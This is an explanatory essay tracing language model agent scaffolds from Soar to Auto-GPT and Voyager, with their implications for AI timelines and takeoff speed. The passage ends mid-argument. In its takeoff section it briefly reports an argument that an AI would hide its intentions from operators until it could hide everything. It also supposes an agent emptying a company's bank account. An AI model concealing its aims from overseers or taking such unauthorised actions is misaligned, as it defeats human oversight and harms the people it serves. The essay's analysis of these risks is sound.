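# Language model cognitive architectures and what they imply for AI timelines and takeoff speed

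## What language models lack, and what timelines and takeoff mean

A language model cognitive architecture is a program that calls a language model repeatedly and gives it memory, planning, self-checking and tools, so that the combined system can pursue a goal over many steps. The language model is a neural network trained to predict text. On its own, it answers a single request and stops. In 2023 several writers on AI safety argued that these combined systems would bring general AI soon, but gradually, with visible failures on the way that would give society time to react.

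### One call to a language model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token given all the tokens before it, which Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) write as P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*. After "I went to the", for instance, both "market" and "beach" are likely. The software that runs the model picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. In one call, the software repeats this loop to produce a full answer, stopping when the model produces a token that marks the end of its turn or when it reaches a length limit.

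The model can draw on two sources of information during a call. Its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, hold general knowledge from training and normally stay fixed while people use the model. Everything particular to the task has to be in the context window, the text that the model can take into account at once, including the answer it is still writing. The AI company Anthropic likens this window to a working memory in *Context windows*. The windows of current flagship Claude models hold up to a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context*.

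The model keeps nothing from a call after it ends. A chatbot seems to remember the start of a conversation because a program sends the whole transcript back with every new message. Anthropic describes its developer interface as "stateless" by default and tells developers to include the full history in each request. It notes that they can also insert replies the model never gave. With a newer option, the company's servers can hold the conversation between requests, until five minutes after the last one, but the model still receives earlier messages only as text.

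A bare model also does nothing between calls. It cannot check the time or detect a new email, and if it writes "send the reply", no reply goes out until another program reads those words and acts on them. Engineers call that program a scaffold, harness or wrapper. A language model agent is a model and its scaffold pursuing a goal over many steps.

### Memory and control in people

Psychologists divide human memory by what it does. Working memory holds the small amount of information a person is using at the moment, such as the digits to carry in a sum. Episodic memory stores past experiences, including when and where they happened. Semantic memory stores facts, but not when or where the person learned them, and procedural memory stores skills.

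*Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) includes a short exercise that uses all of these. The reader imagines the word WOW, rotates it until it is upside down, and says when they last saw the sister of the person it now names. The rotated word is MOM. Semantic memory supplies the fact that the reader's mother has a sister, and episodic memory supplies the last meeting with her. Working memory holds the intermediate results, and procedural memory provides the skill of understanding the instructions and following them in order.

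Executive function is an umbrella term for the mental abilities people use to choose goals, direct attention, check progress and notice errors. A cook who smells burning while making a sauce uses it to turn down the oven and then return to the right step of the recipe.

By this scheme, a bare language model has something like a very large working memory and a vast store of facts, but it has no episodic memory of earlier sessions and nothing to maintain its goal after a call ends. The parallel is loose, because human working memory holds only a handful of items, while a model can hold the text of three novels. A model can also write a plan and correct it within a single answer. But a week-long project needs records that outlast the call and some process that returns to them, which the model alone doesn't provide.

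### Soar and ACT-R

Researchers were building these faculties into software long before language models could do useful work. A cognitive architecture in the older sense is a fixed set of memories, decision procedures and learning mechanisms, into which a programmer loads the knowledge for a particular task. The two oldest and most widely used are Soar, which dates from the early 1980s, and ACT-R. ACT-R grew out of a model called ACT, short for ["Adaptive Control of Thought", as *A Novel Skill Modeling Approach* (2025) explains].

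Both run on production rules, each of which pairs a condition with an action. Sumers and colleagues reproduce the rules for a thermostat that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, described in 1972. The thermostat turns the furnace on if it is off and the temperature is below 70 degrees, and turns it off if it is on and the temperature is above 72. If the temperature falls below 32, the thermostat calls for repairs and switches on an electric heater. An architecture adds a working memory, which the rules' conditions are checked against, and a way to choose when several actions are possible.

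Soar makes that choice in a repeated decision cycle. For example, an agent might have to build a tower of blocks. New information from its sensors enters working memory, and all the rules that match then fire in parallel. Some propose operators, which are possible actions such as moving a block to the table. Others evaluate the proposals, for example by rejecting any that would take apart the finished part of the tower. A fixed procedure selects one operator, and further rules carry it out by sending commands to the robot's arm. At the end of each decision, Soar also stores a snapshot of the situation in its episodic memory, which the agent can later search with a partial description.

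Sometimes Soar's rules propose nothing, or propose two options without giving a way to choose between them. Soar treats this as an impasse and creates a subproblem, in which it uses the same cycle to work out what to do next. The agent may imagine the result of each move or search its memories. Once it finds an answer, a mechanism called chunking traces the reasoning back to the facts the answer depended on and turns them into a new rule. The next time the same situation comes up, the agent acts without deliberating. Soar therefore uses one general cycle for both planning and self-monitoring, and both get faster with practice.

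ACT-R has much the same parts as Soar, but Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, describes it as primarily a tool for modelling human behaviour, whereas Soar is meant for building capable AI agents. Soar's working memory can grow without limit, while ACT-R's is a fixed set of buffers that each hold one small bundle of information, so an ACT-R model often has to store intermediate results in long-term memory and fetch them back. ACT-R also selects only one rule at a time, and each selection corresponds to about 50 milliseconds of human thought. These limits make ACT-R harder to use for complex agents but better at reproducing the constraints on human short-term memory.

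TacAir-Soar, a simulated military pilot built in the 1990s with more than 8,000 rules, flew the full range of US tactical missions for fixed-wing aircraft in training simulations and changed its plans in flight. A later Soar agent, Rosie, learned more than 60 games and puzzles from spoken or written instruction. Soar has controlled more than 20 kinds of robot, and some of its agents have run for 30 days without interruption.

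Yet each agent knew only what its programmers had encoded or what it could build from that. Sumers and colleagues say AI researchers lost interest because the architectures worked only in domains that logical statements could describe and needed many rules written in advance. Laird, who had by then worked on Soar for 40 years, reached a similar conclusion. On a list of human capabilities, Laird rated eight as present in Soar, five as partial and two, a sense of self and common sense, as absent. Laird most missed an ability to "bootstrap", or grow from a starting stock of knowledge into a competent agent across many tasks, and even Rosie did not get far without close human guidance.

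Language models have nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses to Soar and ACT-R. They have broad everyday knowledge that nobody wrote down as rules, but they lack lasting memory and a cycle of action. Researchers have combined the two in different ways. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses language models to write Soar's rules from descriptions in ordinary language. The more influential approach replaces the rule matching in Soar and ACT-R with a language model and builds the memories and the cycle around it.

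### Timelines and takeoff speed

Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. The level matters because people use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) differently. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* defines it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", while others mean AI roughly equal to humans. Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from about human level to far beyond it.

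In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano instead called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, which Christiano took as the normal rate, doubling takes about 23 years. So Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be an economic upheaval, and it could fit within Bostrom's moderate category.

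AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* applied the test to history, checking whether the world economy had ever doubled in some number of years without first doubling in four times as many. It found one such case between 4000 and 3000 BC, and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. Estimates for such early dates are sparse, but on these figures a fast takeoff would break a pattern that has held for about 5,000 years.

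Christiano expected a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the finished one, and a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would already transform the economy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading proponent of the opposite view, went through the essay line by line in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI abruptly took over, without a boom first. Yudkowsky argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10% of the human effect on the world. Christiano had anticipated this comparison and argued that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies will improve AI to make it useful. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had still found a small change that made a mind far more general, so such changes exist and AI developers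 may find one.

The key question is whether general intelligence has a core that arrives more or less all at once, or whether useful abilities accumulate piece by piece. One evolutionary precedent is not enough to settle this, but it does show that a technology can be nearly complete without having nearly its full effect.

Measuring takeoff by output also has a drawback. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a forum post, objects that AI could improve steadily and still barely affect the world economy until just before transforming it. In his reply, Christiano considers a simple case in which AI substitutes perfectly for human labour, human output stays at 100, and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100 to 300, raising the total from 200 to 400. The total nearly doubled over the preceding four years, from about 101 to 200, so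 with a little growth in human output the takeoff just counts as slow. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the one-year doubling starts when AI output is only 50. The total has then grown from about 100 to 150 in four years, so the takeoff counts as fast, even though AI improved at a constant rate.

Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at 30% when he wrote *Takeoff speeds*, and raised it to 40–50% in the reply, mostly in scenarios close to the boundary between fast and slow. Two factors could make a fast takeoff less likely. People and AI working together may produce more than the sum of their separate outputs, and new computers take time to build. Other researchers measure takeoff without using world output. Tom Davidson, whose model is the subject of *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, measures the time between AI that could automate 20% of jobs and AI that could automate all of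 them.

"Gradual" and "sudden" describe takeoff more clearly than "slow" and "fast", because a "slow" takeoff can take only a few years. A sudden takeoff is a jump within days or months. Either kind could come early or late.

| | Gradual takeoff | Sudden takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Early arrival (within about a decade of 2023) | Useful but flawed systems spread within a few years, and each generation is somewhat better than the last | AI still has modest effects when one system passes human level and, within days or months, far exceeds it |
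| Late arrival (several decades after 2023) | AI takes over more work decade by decade, and passes human level in an economy it has already changed | Decades of limited progress end when a new method brings AI from well below human level to far above it |

Timelines and takeoff speed are independent by definition, but one may influence the other. *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a forum discussion of OpenAI's February 2023 essay, quotes a passage that uses the same two-by-two scheme. Many at OpenAI thought that an early arrival with a slow takeoff was the safest of the four cases, and that an early arrival made a slow takeoff more likely. Under Christiano's test, however, an early arrival leaves little time for a takeoff to qualify as slow. If output first doubled within a year starting in 2032, a four-year doubling would have to begin by 2028.

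OpenAI's reasoning relied on the idea of overhang, which is capability that existing models could yield with little further investment and that may therefore arrive suddenly. For example, if developers stopped work on AGI for ten years while chips kept improving, the result would be a compute overhang, and the first group to resume might need only a small cluster of computers to run a very powerful system. Scaffolds can also leave an overhang. If a model can already manage a long project but has nowhere to keep its notes, a programmer who adds memory could make it much more capable without training anything new. Christiano argued in 2023 that it was safer to use up such gains early.

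A warning shot is a visible AI failure, short of catastrophe, that could lead people to take greater dangers seriously. If an agent emptied a company's bank account while trying to pay an invoice, that might be a warning shot. A gradual takeoff allows more time for such failures, because weak systems would be in use before strong ones. OpenAI thinks a gradual transition also gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening and "to put regulation in place".

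Yudkowsky doubted both that the warnings would come and that anyone would heed them. He argued that an AI able to hide only 95% of what its actions meant would wait until it could hide everything, because its operators might otherwise catch it. He cited Covid as an example of a slow response to a known danger. Well into the pandemic, US regulators were still working at their usual pace, and rich countries that already had most of the vaccines they needed were not rushing to build more factories.

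## 2022 to 2023: how memory, planning and tools were added to language models

Between January 2022 and the summer of 2023, researchers gave language models rough versions of most of the abilities the models lacked, usually without retraining them. They changed the prompt (the text a program sends to the model) and wrote ordinary code to store the model's output and carry out its commands.

### Chain of thought

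People often prompted language models with a few example questions and their answers, followed by a new question. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added the intermediate steps between each example question and its answer. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The ordinary prompt gives only the answer, 11, while the new one first explains that two cans of three make six balls and that 5 + 6 = 11.

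A language model imitates the format of the examples in its prompt. One question was about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. After examples that gave only the answers, the model answered 27. After examples that also showed the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. This intermediate reasoning is called a chain of thought. Once the model has written "3", that number is in its context window, and the model can use it in the next step.

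Wei and colleagues wrote eight worked examples and tested them on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. The examples raised the score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, from 17.9% to 56.9%, and that of OpenAI's GPT-3 from 15.6% to 46.9%. Small models got worse because they wrote fluent but illogical reasoning, and a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights fell from 4.0% to 2.4%. The examples drew out an ability that only the larger models had. This is a clear case of overhang, since a page of text more than tripled the score of a model that had already been trained.

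To check whether the gain came simply from producing more tokens before the answer, Wei and colleagues had LaMDA, another Google model, write a row of dots instead of reasoning. LaMDA scored 6.4% with dots, 6.5% with ordinary examples and 14.3% with a chain of thought. It scored 6.1% when the reasoning came after the answer, so the steps had to be in words and come first. In a sample of 50 wrong answers, 46% had a nearly correct chain of thought with a minor slip, such as a miscalculation. When a Python program did the arithmetic, LaMDA's score rose to 17.8%.

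### ReAct: acting between thoughts

A calculator fixes a model's arithmetic errors but not its factual ones. If the model gets a date wrong in its first step, the later steps build on the error. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), named for "reasoning" and "acting", let the model look things up as it reasoned.

At each step t, an agent has a context cₜ, which is everything it has observed and done so far, and picks its next action from a set A. ReAct enlarges this set to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible pieces of text. If the model writes a thought, which is a member of L, the scaffold adds it to the context, so that cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, thought), and nothing happens in the outside world. If the model writes an action, the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the context as an observation. For factual questions, the model had three actions: search for a Wikipedia page and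 read its first five sentences, find the next sentence on the page that contains a given phrase, and finish with an answer.

On factual questions the results were mixed. ReAct scored 27.4% on HotpotQA, whose questions require information from at least two Wikipedia passages, while chain of thought alone scored 29.4%. On Fever, a test of checking claims, ReAct scored 60.9% and chain of thought 56.3%. Yao and colleagues read 200 of the HotpotQA transcripts. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures with chain of thought and none of those with ReAct. But ReAct made more reasoning errors, and often repeated the same thought and action. In 23% of its failures, a search had returned nothing useful. The best results came from combining the two methods, switching from one to the other when the first failed or its answer seemed uncertain.

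The gains were larger on tasks with many actions. ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated household, where a goal such as examining a sheet of paper under a desk lamp can take more than 50 steps. With the best of six prompts, ReAct completed 71% of 134 games. The best prompt without thoughts completed fewer, 45%, because the agent lost track of where things were or failed to split the goal into parts. In WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products, ReAct bought an item that met every requirement in 40% of cases. The rate was 30.1% without thoughts and 59.6% for expert humans.

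*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for these gains. In its experiments, ReAct's performance in tasks such as ALFWorld depended on how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the new task, not on the alternation of thoughts and actions or the content of the thoughts. Even replacing words with synonyms could disrupt the agent's performance. Similarity can't explain the whole gap between 45% and 71%, because Yao and colleagues used the same examples in both conditions and removed only the thoughts. But they took those examples from the same type of task as each test game, so their results are weak evidence that the method would work on a task without a closely matching example.

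### Reflexion: keeping notes on failures

When a ReAct agent fails and starts again, its context is empty, so it has learned nothing from the failure. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added a memory that lasts from one attempt to the next. An actor, which can be a ReAct agent, attempts the task, and an evaluator scores the attempt. If it failed, a language model reads the transcript and writes a short note on what went wrong. The scaffold puts the note in the actor's context for the next attempt, and keeps only the last one to three notes to save space.

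In one ALFWorld game, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It found both on desk 1, but took the mug to desk 2 and tried twice to switch on a lamp that wasn't there. After failing, it wrote a note that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should go there first. On the second attempt it did so and succeeded within a few moves.

With up to a dozen rounds of this, the agent completed 130 of the 134 games. An agent that retried without notes stopped improving after six or seven attempts. The evaluator in the best run was a crude rule that stopped an attempt if the agent repeated the same action with the same result more than three times or took more than 30 actions.

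Reflexion also raised GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 80% to 91%. The agent wrote up to six tests for its own program, revised the program if any of them failed, and submitted it once they all passed. On MBPP, a similar set of problems, the score fell from 80% to 77% because the agent's tests were less reliable. There, 16% of the programs that passed the tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

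Shinn and colleagues then removed one part at a time, using 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust:

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 60% |
| Written self-criticism, but no tests | 52% |
| Tests, but no written self-criticism | 60% |
| Both | 68% |

Without tests, the agent couldn't tell a correct program from a faulty one, and needlessly changed programs that already worked. Self-criticism therefore helps when something outside the model shows whether the attempt succeeded, and can do harm otherwise. Some other results depended on feedback that real users could not supply. On HotpotQA, the agent was told after each attempt whether its answer matched the official one. In WebShop, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts because the agent wasn't improving and its notes didn't help. A weaker model, StarChat, gained nothing from the method on HumanEval.

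Researchers were still using the design in 2026, when *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* described an agent that combines ReAct with Reflexion and keeps at most three notes.

### HuggingGPT: choosing tools by description

ReAct had few actions, and its prompt showed the model how to use them. Shen, Song and colleagues (2023) designed *HuggingGPT* to let a language model choose among a large and growing collection of tools. The tools were AI models from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for purposes such as recognising objects or generating speech. Most come with a written description that a language model can read.

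HuggingGPT handles a request in four stages. First, the language model turns the request into a list of tasks and marks which tasks need the output of others. Second, it picks a tool for each task. The tool descriptions wouldn't all fit in the context window, so the scaffold discards tools of the wrong type, ranks the rest by downloads, and shows the model only the top few. Third, the scaffold runs the chosen tools, passing results from one to another and running independent tasks at the same time. Fourth, the language model reads all the results and writes a reply.

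HuggingGPT received one request for a new image that copied the pose of a person in an existing picture, along with a spoken description. It divided this into six tasks, in a sequence nobody had programmed, and waited for the pose detector to finish before starting the image generator. Developers could also add a tool by supplying only its description, with no retraining.

Human judges tried 130 requests with GPT-3.5 in control. They rated 78% of its plans and 84% of its tool choices as rational, and found that it had resolved 63% of the requests. That is close to the 66% expected if mistakes at the two stages were independent (0.78 × 0.84). Planning was harder on 46 complex requests for which experts had written the correct plans. GPT-4 matched the expert's plan for 41% of the requests that needed a simple sequence of tasks, and GPT-3.5 for 18%.

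### Generative Agents: searching a long memory

Reflexion could put all its notes in the prompt because there were at most three. An agent that runs for days collects thousands of records, so it needs a way to find the few that matter. *Generative Agents* (2023) tackled this problem in Smallville, a simulated village with 25 characters controlled by GPT-3.5. Each character has a memory stream, which is a list of everything it has observed, with the times. Before a character acts, the scaffold scores every memory and puts the highest-scoring ones in the prompt:

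score = w₁ × recency + w₂ × importance + w₃ × relevance

Recency starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for every hour in the game since the character last retrieved the memory. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives when the scaffold first stores the memory. Tidying a room got a 2, and asking someone out on a date got an 8. For relevance, a model converts the memory and the current situation into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the scaffold calculates how similar the two are. The scaffold then rescales recency, importance and relevance so that the lowest value of each in the memory stream becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. In Smallville, all three weights were 1.

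For example, suppose Isabella, who runs the village cafe, is wondering who could help her decorate it for a party. An hour ago, she noticed the refrigerator was empty. A day ago, Maria said she loved decorating. Suppose also that the memories in her stream range from 0.786 (48 hours old) to 1 in recency, from 1 to 10 in importance, and from 0.1 to 0.9 in similarity to the current question.

| | "The refrigerator is empty" | "Maria loves decorating" |
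|---|---|---|
| Recency | 0.995¹ = 0.995, rescaled to 0.98 | 0.995²⁴ = 0.887, rescaled to 0.47 |
| Importance | 2, rescaled to 0.11 | 7, rescaled to 0.67 |
| Relevance | 0.3, rescaled to 0.25 | 0.7, rescaled to 0.75 |
| Score | 1.34 | 1.89 |

Maria's remark scores higher, so it is more likely to enter the context window. This result depends on the weights. If recency counted three times as much, the refrigerator would score higher, by 3.29 to 2.83.

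Retrieval alone left the characters rather shallow. When asked whom he would most like to spend an hour with, a student called Klaus chose Wolfgang, a neighbour he passed often but hardly knew. The scaffold therefore made each character reflect whenever the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. It gave the model the 100 latest records and prompted it for three general questions they could answer. It then retrieved memories relevant to each question and prompted the model for conclusions, with the evidence for each. One conclusion was that Klaus was dedicated to his research. The scaffold stored these conclusions as new memories, which later reflections could build on. With reflection added, Klaus chose Maria, who was also doing research.

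Characters also needed plans. If the scaffold only prompted the model for what Klaus should do now, Klaus ate lunch at 12:00, then again at 12:30 and 1:00. So each morning the model wrote a plan for the day in five to eight parts, then divided it into hours and finally into blocks of 5 to 15 minutes. The scaffold stored the plan in the memory stream, and the character could change it if something unexpected happened.

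In the best-known episode, the researchers gave Isabella the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party and gave Maria a crush on Klaus. Isabella invited customers and decorated the cafe with Maria's help, and Maria asked Klaus to come with her. Five characters turned up at the right time. The episode shows that stored text can keep characters pursuing a goal across many separate calls to a model. The aim was believable behaviour and Smallville had no difficult tasks, so the episode isn't evidence that the characters could do anything difficult.

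### Auto-GPT and BabyAGI: the whole loop

In the spring of 2023, two people outside the large AI companies combined planning, tools and memory in programs that anyone could download. Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, released Auto-GPT, and Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, released BabyAGI. Auto-GPT splits a goal into subgoals and pursues them in a loop like ReAct's, according to Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, who later tested their own agent against it. BabyAGI puts more emphasis on the list of tasks, which the model extends and reorders after each result. In simplified form, both work like this:

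```
goal = the user's request
subgoals = model("List the steps needed to reach this goal", goal)

while subgoals is not empty:
    subgoal = first item in subgoals
    notes   = search(memory, subgoal)
    action  = model("Choose an action", goal, subgoal, notes, tools)
    result  = run(action)
    verdict = model("Is the subgoal complete?", subgoal, result)
    save(memory, subgoal, action, result, verdict)
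    subgoals = model("Update the list", goal, subgoals, result, verdict)
```

Each call to `model` starts fresh, with only the text in the brackets as input. Suppose a user asks such an agent to order a hairbrush for less than $15. The table shows the main calls and leaves out some routine ones.

| Call | What enters the context window | What the model writes | What the scaffold does next |
|---|---|---|---|
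| Plan | The goal | Find brushes, choose one, buy it | Saves the list of subgoals |
| Act | The goal, "find brushes", the list of tools | A command to search a shop | Runs the search, which finds four brushes |
| Evaluate | "Find brushes", the four results | Complete | Stores the results and crosses off the subgoal |
| Act | The goal, "choose one", the four results from memory | The paddle brush at $9 | Stores the choice |
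| Act | The goal, "buy it", the choice, an address saved from an earlier order, the list of tools | A command to place the order | Sends the order, but the brush is out of stock |
| Evaluate | "Buy it", the shop's error message | Not complete | Stores the failure |
| Update | The goal, the remaining subgoal, the failure | Choose a different brush, then buy it | Saves the new list |
| Act | The goal, "choose a different brush", the four results, the note about the paddle brush | The round brush at $12 | Stores the choice and continues |

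The context window includes the goal whenever the agent has to choose an action, so the $15 limit is still available after several calls. The loop is a simple form of executive function because it keeps track of the goal, checks progress and reacts to errors. The memory search keeps each prompt short. This mattered more in 2023 than it does now, since Shen and colleagues described even a context window of 32,000 tokens as too small for their purposes.

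The weak point is the evaluation, because nothing in the loop checks it. If the model mistook a brush in the shopping basket for a completed order, it would cross off the last subgoal and stop without ordering the brush. Auto-GPT's early users soon saw it repeat steps or stray from its task.

### Voyager: a library of skills

Auto-GPT could remember past events, but not how to do things. Voyager plays Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build increasingly advanced tools, and it stores the skills it learns as working programs. It uses GPT-4 through OpenAI's standard API, so the model's weights never change.

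Voyager first prompts GPT-4 for a suitable next task, given what the agent is carrying, what is nearby and which tasks it has already completed or failed. GPT-4 then writes a program to do the task, and the scaffold runs it in the game. If the program fails, the scaffold returns the error to GPT-4, which revises the program. In one case, the error showed that Minecraft has no acacia axe, and GPT-4 rewrote the program to make a wooden one. A separate call to GPT-4 checks whether the task is complete and, if not, suggests what to change. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent moves on to another task.

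When a program succeeds, the scaffold saves it in a skill library along with an embedding of its description. For each new task, the scaffold adds the five most relevant skills to the prompt. New programs can call old ones. For example, a program for fighting zombies can call one for making a sword.

Wang and colleagues gave each agent up to 160 rounds of prompting and ran each test three times. Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other agents. They also counted the average number of rounds before an agent made its first tool of each kind:

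| Agent | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | never | never | never | never |
| Reflexion | never | never | never | never |
| Auto-GPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | never |
| Voyager without its skill library | 7 | 9 | 29 | never |
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102, in one run of three |

The skill library made little difference to the early tools but may have helped with the later ones. Wang and colleagues tested the library more directly by placing the agents in a new world with no items and giving them four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass. Voyager completed all 12 runs. Without its library, it completed 11 but needed more rounds. Auto-GPT completed none on its own and 4 with Voyager's library.

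So the library sped Voyager up and helped another agent, but it was not the main reason for Voyager's lead. In the new world, GPT-4 broke the tasks into subgoals for both agents, so Auto-GPT's main remaining handicap was that it had no self-verification. This fits what Shinn and colleagues found when they removed the tests from Reflexion.

The comparison is limited because none of the other agents was designed for Minecraft, so Wang and colleagues had to adapt them, and because they ran each test only three times. Voyager also acted through commands, such as one for mining a block, and did not have to interpret the picture on the screen or control a character's movements directly. Even so, Voyager improved with practice while its underlying language model stayed the same.

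### CoALA: a common description

By mid-2023, research groups were using different terms for similar parts of their agents. Sumers and colleagues proposed a shared framework, Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents (CoALA), which describes an agent by its memories, its possible actions and how it chooses between them.

CoALA borrows working, episodic, semantic and procedural memory from psychology and Soar. Its working memory lasts from one model call to the next, and the scaffold selects parts of it to build each prompt, so it is not quite the same as the context window. Procedural memory consists of the model's weights and the agent's code. An agent can start with empty episodic and semantic memories, but its designer has to supply some procedures for it to do anything.

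External actions affect or consult something outside the agent, such as a website, a robot or a person. The three kinds of internal action are retrieval, which copies information from long-term memory into working memory; reasoning, which uses the language model to produce new information in working memory; and learning, which writes to long-term memory. When it isn't obvious whether an action is internal or external, Sumers and colleagues suggest asking who controls the resource. The live Wikipedia is external because other people can change it, but a private copy that only the agent can edit could count as part of its memory.

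In each decision cycle, the agent uses reasoning and retrieval to propose one or more actions, evaluates them and selects one. The selected action may be external or an act of learning. The agent then carries it out, observes the result and starts again.

Sumers and colleagues classified ReAct, Generative Agents and Voyager themselves. The other rows of this table apply their categories to the remaining systems.

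| System | Long-term memory it writes to | External actions | Internal actions | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | None | Giving an answer | Reasoning | Produces one answer |
| ReAct | None | Wikipedia, a text game, a web shop | Reasoning | Proposes one action at a time |
| Reflexion | Semantic: lessons from failures | As for ReAct | Reasoning, retrieval, learning | As for ReAct, with an evaluation after each attempt |
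| HuggingGPT | None | Other AI models | Reasoning | Proposes a whole plan at the start |
| Generative Agents | Episodic and semantic: events and reflections | A game world, conversation | Reasoning, retrieval, learning | Makes a plan for the day and revises it |
| Auto-GPT | Episodic: past actions and results | Web searches, files | Reasoning, retrieval, learning | Proposes one action, then evaluates the result |
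| Voyager | Procedural: programs | Minecraft commands | Reasoning, retrieval, learning | Proposes one program, then evaluates the result |

Some of the labels are debatable. Shinn and colleagues call Reflexion's notes episodic memory because they come from particular attempts, while Sumers and colleagues call them semantic memory because a note such as "there is no dishwasher in the kitchen" states a fact.

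The last column shows how little these agents deliberated. They usually proposed a single action and tried it to see whether it worked, whereas Soar could compare several options first. Trial and error is acceptable in a game that resets, but less so when the action is a payment. Sumers and colleagues mention Tree of Thoughts as an exception. It generates several possible next reasoning steps, has the language model evaluate them, and goes back if a path looks unpromising. It had been used only for puzzles and short writing tasks.

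### What the language model replaces

In Soar, programmers write the rules that propose and evaluate actions. In the newer systems, a language model proposes and evaluates the actions. Sumers and colleagues relate the two through production rules, which began as instructions for rewriting strings of symbols. A rule of the form X → XY means that whenever X appears, the system may add Y. A language model similarly continues a prompt X with some text Y, but the choice of Y is partly random. They therefore describe a language model as a probabilistic production system.

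Using a language model removes the need for hand-written rules and logical statements, which had held the older architectures back. A ReAct agent reads a description of the room in ordinary text, and it looks on a desk when it needs a lamp because its model has learned where people keep lamps.

Using a language model in place of rules has drawbacks. A programmer can read a Soar rule and see why it fired, but can't do the same with billions of weights, and the same prompt may lead to different actions on different runs. Soar stops to deliberate when its rules don't determine what to do next, while most of the newer systems deliberated for as long as their programmers had specified, whether the choice was easy or hard. Among the systems of 2022 and 2023, Voyager's skill library comes closest to Soar's chunking, which turns reasoning into new rules, but the library stores only ways of acting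 in the game.

Everything else in these agents was still ordinary code, including the cycle, the prompt templates, the memory search and the list of permitted actions. An agent could in principle rewrite that code too, but Sumers and colleagues knew of no language agent that had learned new ways to make decisions or to learn. They expected such changes to make agents much more adaptable, but warned that an agent that rewrote its own procedures could introduce bugs or "subvert its designers' intentions".

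## 2023: the argument for short timelines, gradual takeoff and warning shots

In April 2023 Auto-GPT and BabyAGI could do little useful work. Seth Herd thought they were important anyway. Herd had spent about 20 years studying how the brain produces executive function, and saw rough versions of the same faculties in programs that had taken days to write. Herd set out the case in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (2023) and expanded it in a longer post on 18 April. ("LLM" stands for large language model, and alignment is the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend.)

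Other writers added to the case that year. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that agents of this kind would be easier to direct. In July, Paul Christiano argued that neglecting them would build up an overhang. In December, Owen Cotton-Barratt explained why progress in language models might slow down near human ability. None of them made the whole argument, but together their claims amount to seven premises:

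| | Premise | Who argued it | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A simple program can cheaply give a language model the faculties it lacks | Herd | Short timelines |
| 2 | The added faculties make one another more useful | Herd | Short timelines |
| 3 | Individuals and small companies can contribute, because they don't have to train a model | Herd | Short timelines |
| 4 | Models that learn by imitating human writing improve more slowly once they near human ability | Cotton-Barratt | Gradual takeoff |
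| 5 | Work on agents now uses up easy gains that would otherwise come in a rush | Christiano | Gradual takeoff |
| 6 | An agent that depends on a company's model is likely to fail visibly, and the company can shut it off | A reader replying to Herd | Warning shots |
| 7 | An agent that takes readable steps towards a goal written in English is easier to direct and check | Herd, Christiano, Cotton-Barratt, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini | Safer agents at a given level of capability |

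### Why general AI might come sooner

Someone who uses a chatbot for a long task supplies the executive function by keeping the goal in mind, writing prompts, judging the answers and deciding what to try next. Auto-GPT's scaffold took over part of this role, and Herd expected even a crude replacement to make the model much more capable.

The main evidence that this took little work was how quickly people had done it. Herd estimated that BabyAGI took about three days to build, with GPT-4 writing the code. Many of the remaining faults also seemed to have obvious fixes. If an agent kept repeating itself, the scaffold could ask the model whether its recent steps looked repetitive. If it strayed from its task, the scaffold could put the main goal back into the context window more often.

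In *On AutoGPT*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz saw similar room for tinkering. He argued that once a model can reliably do larger subtasks, an agent like Auto-GPT can combine them into even larger tasks.

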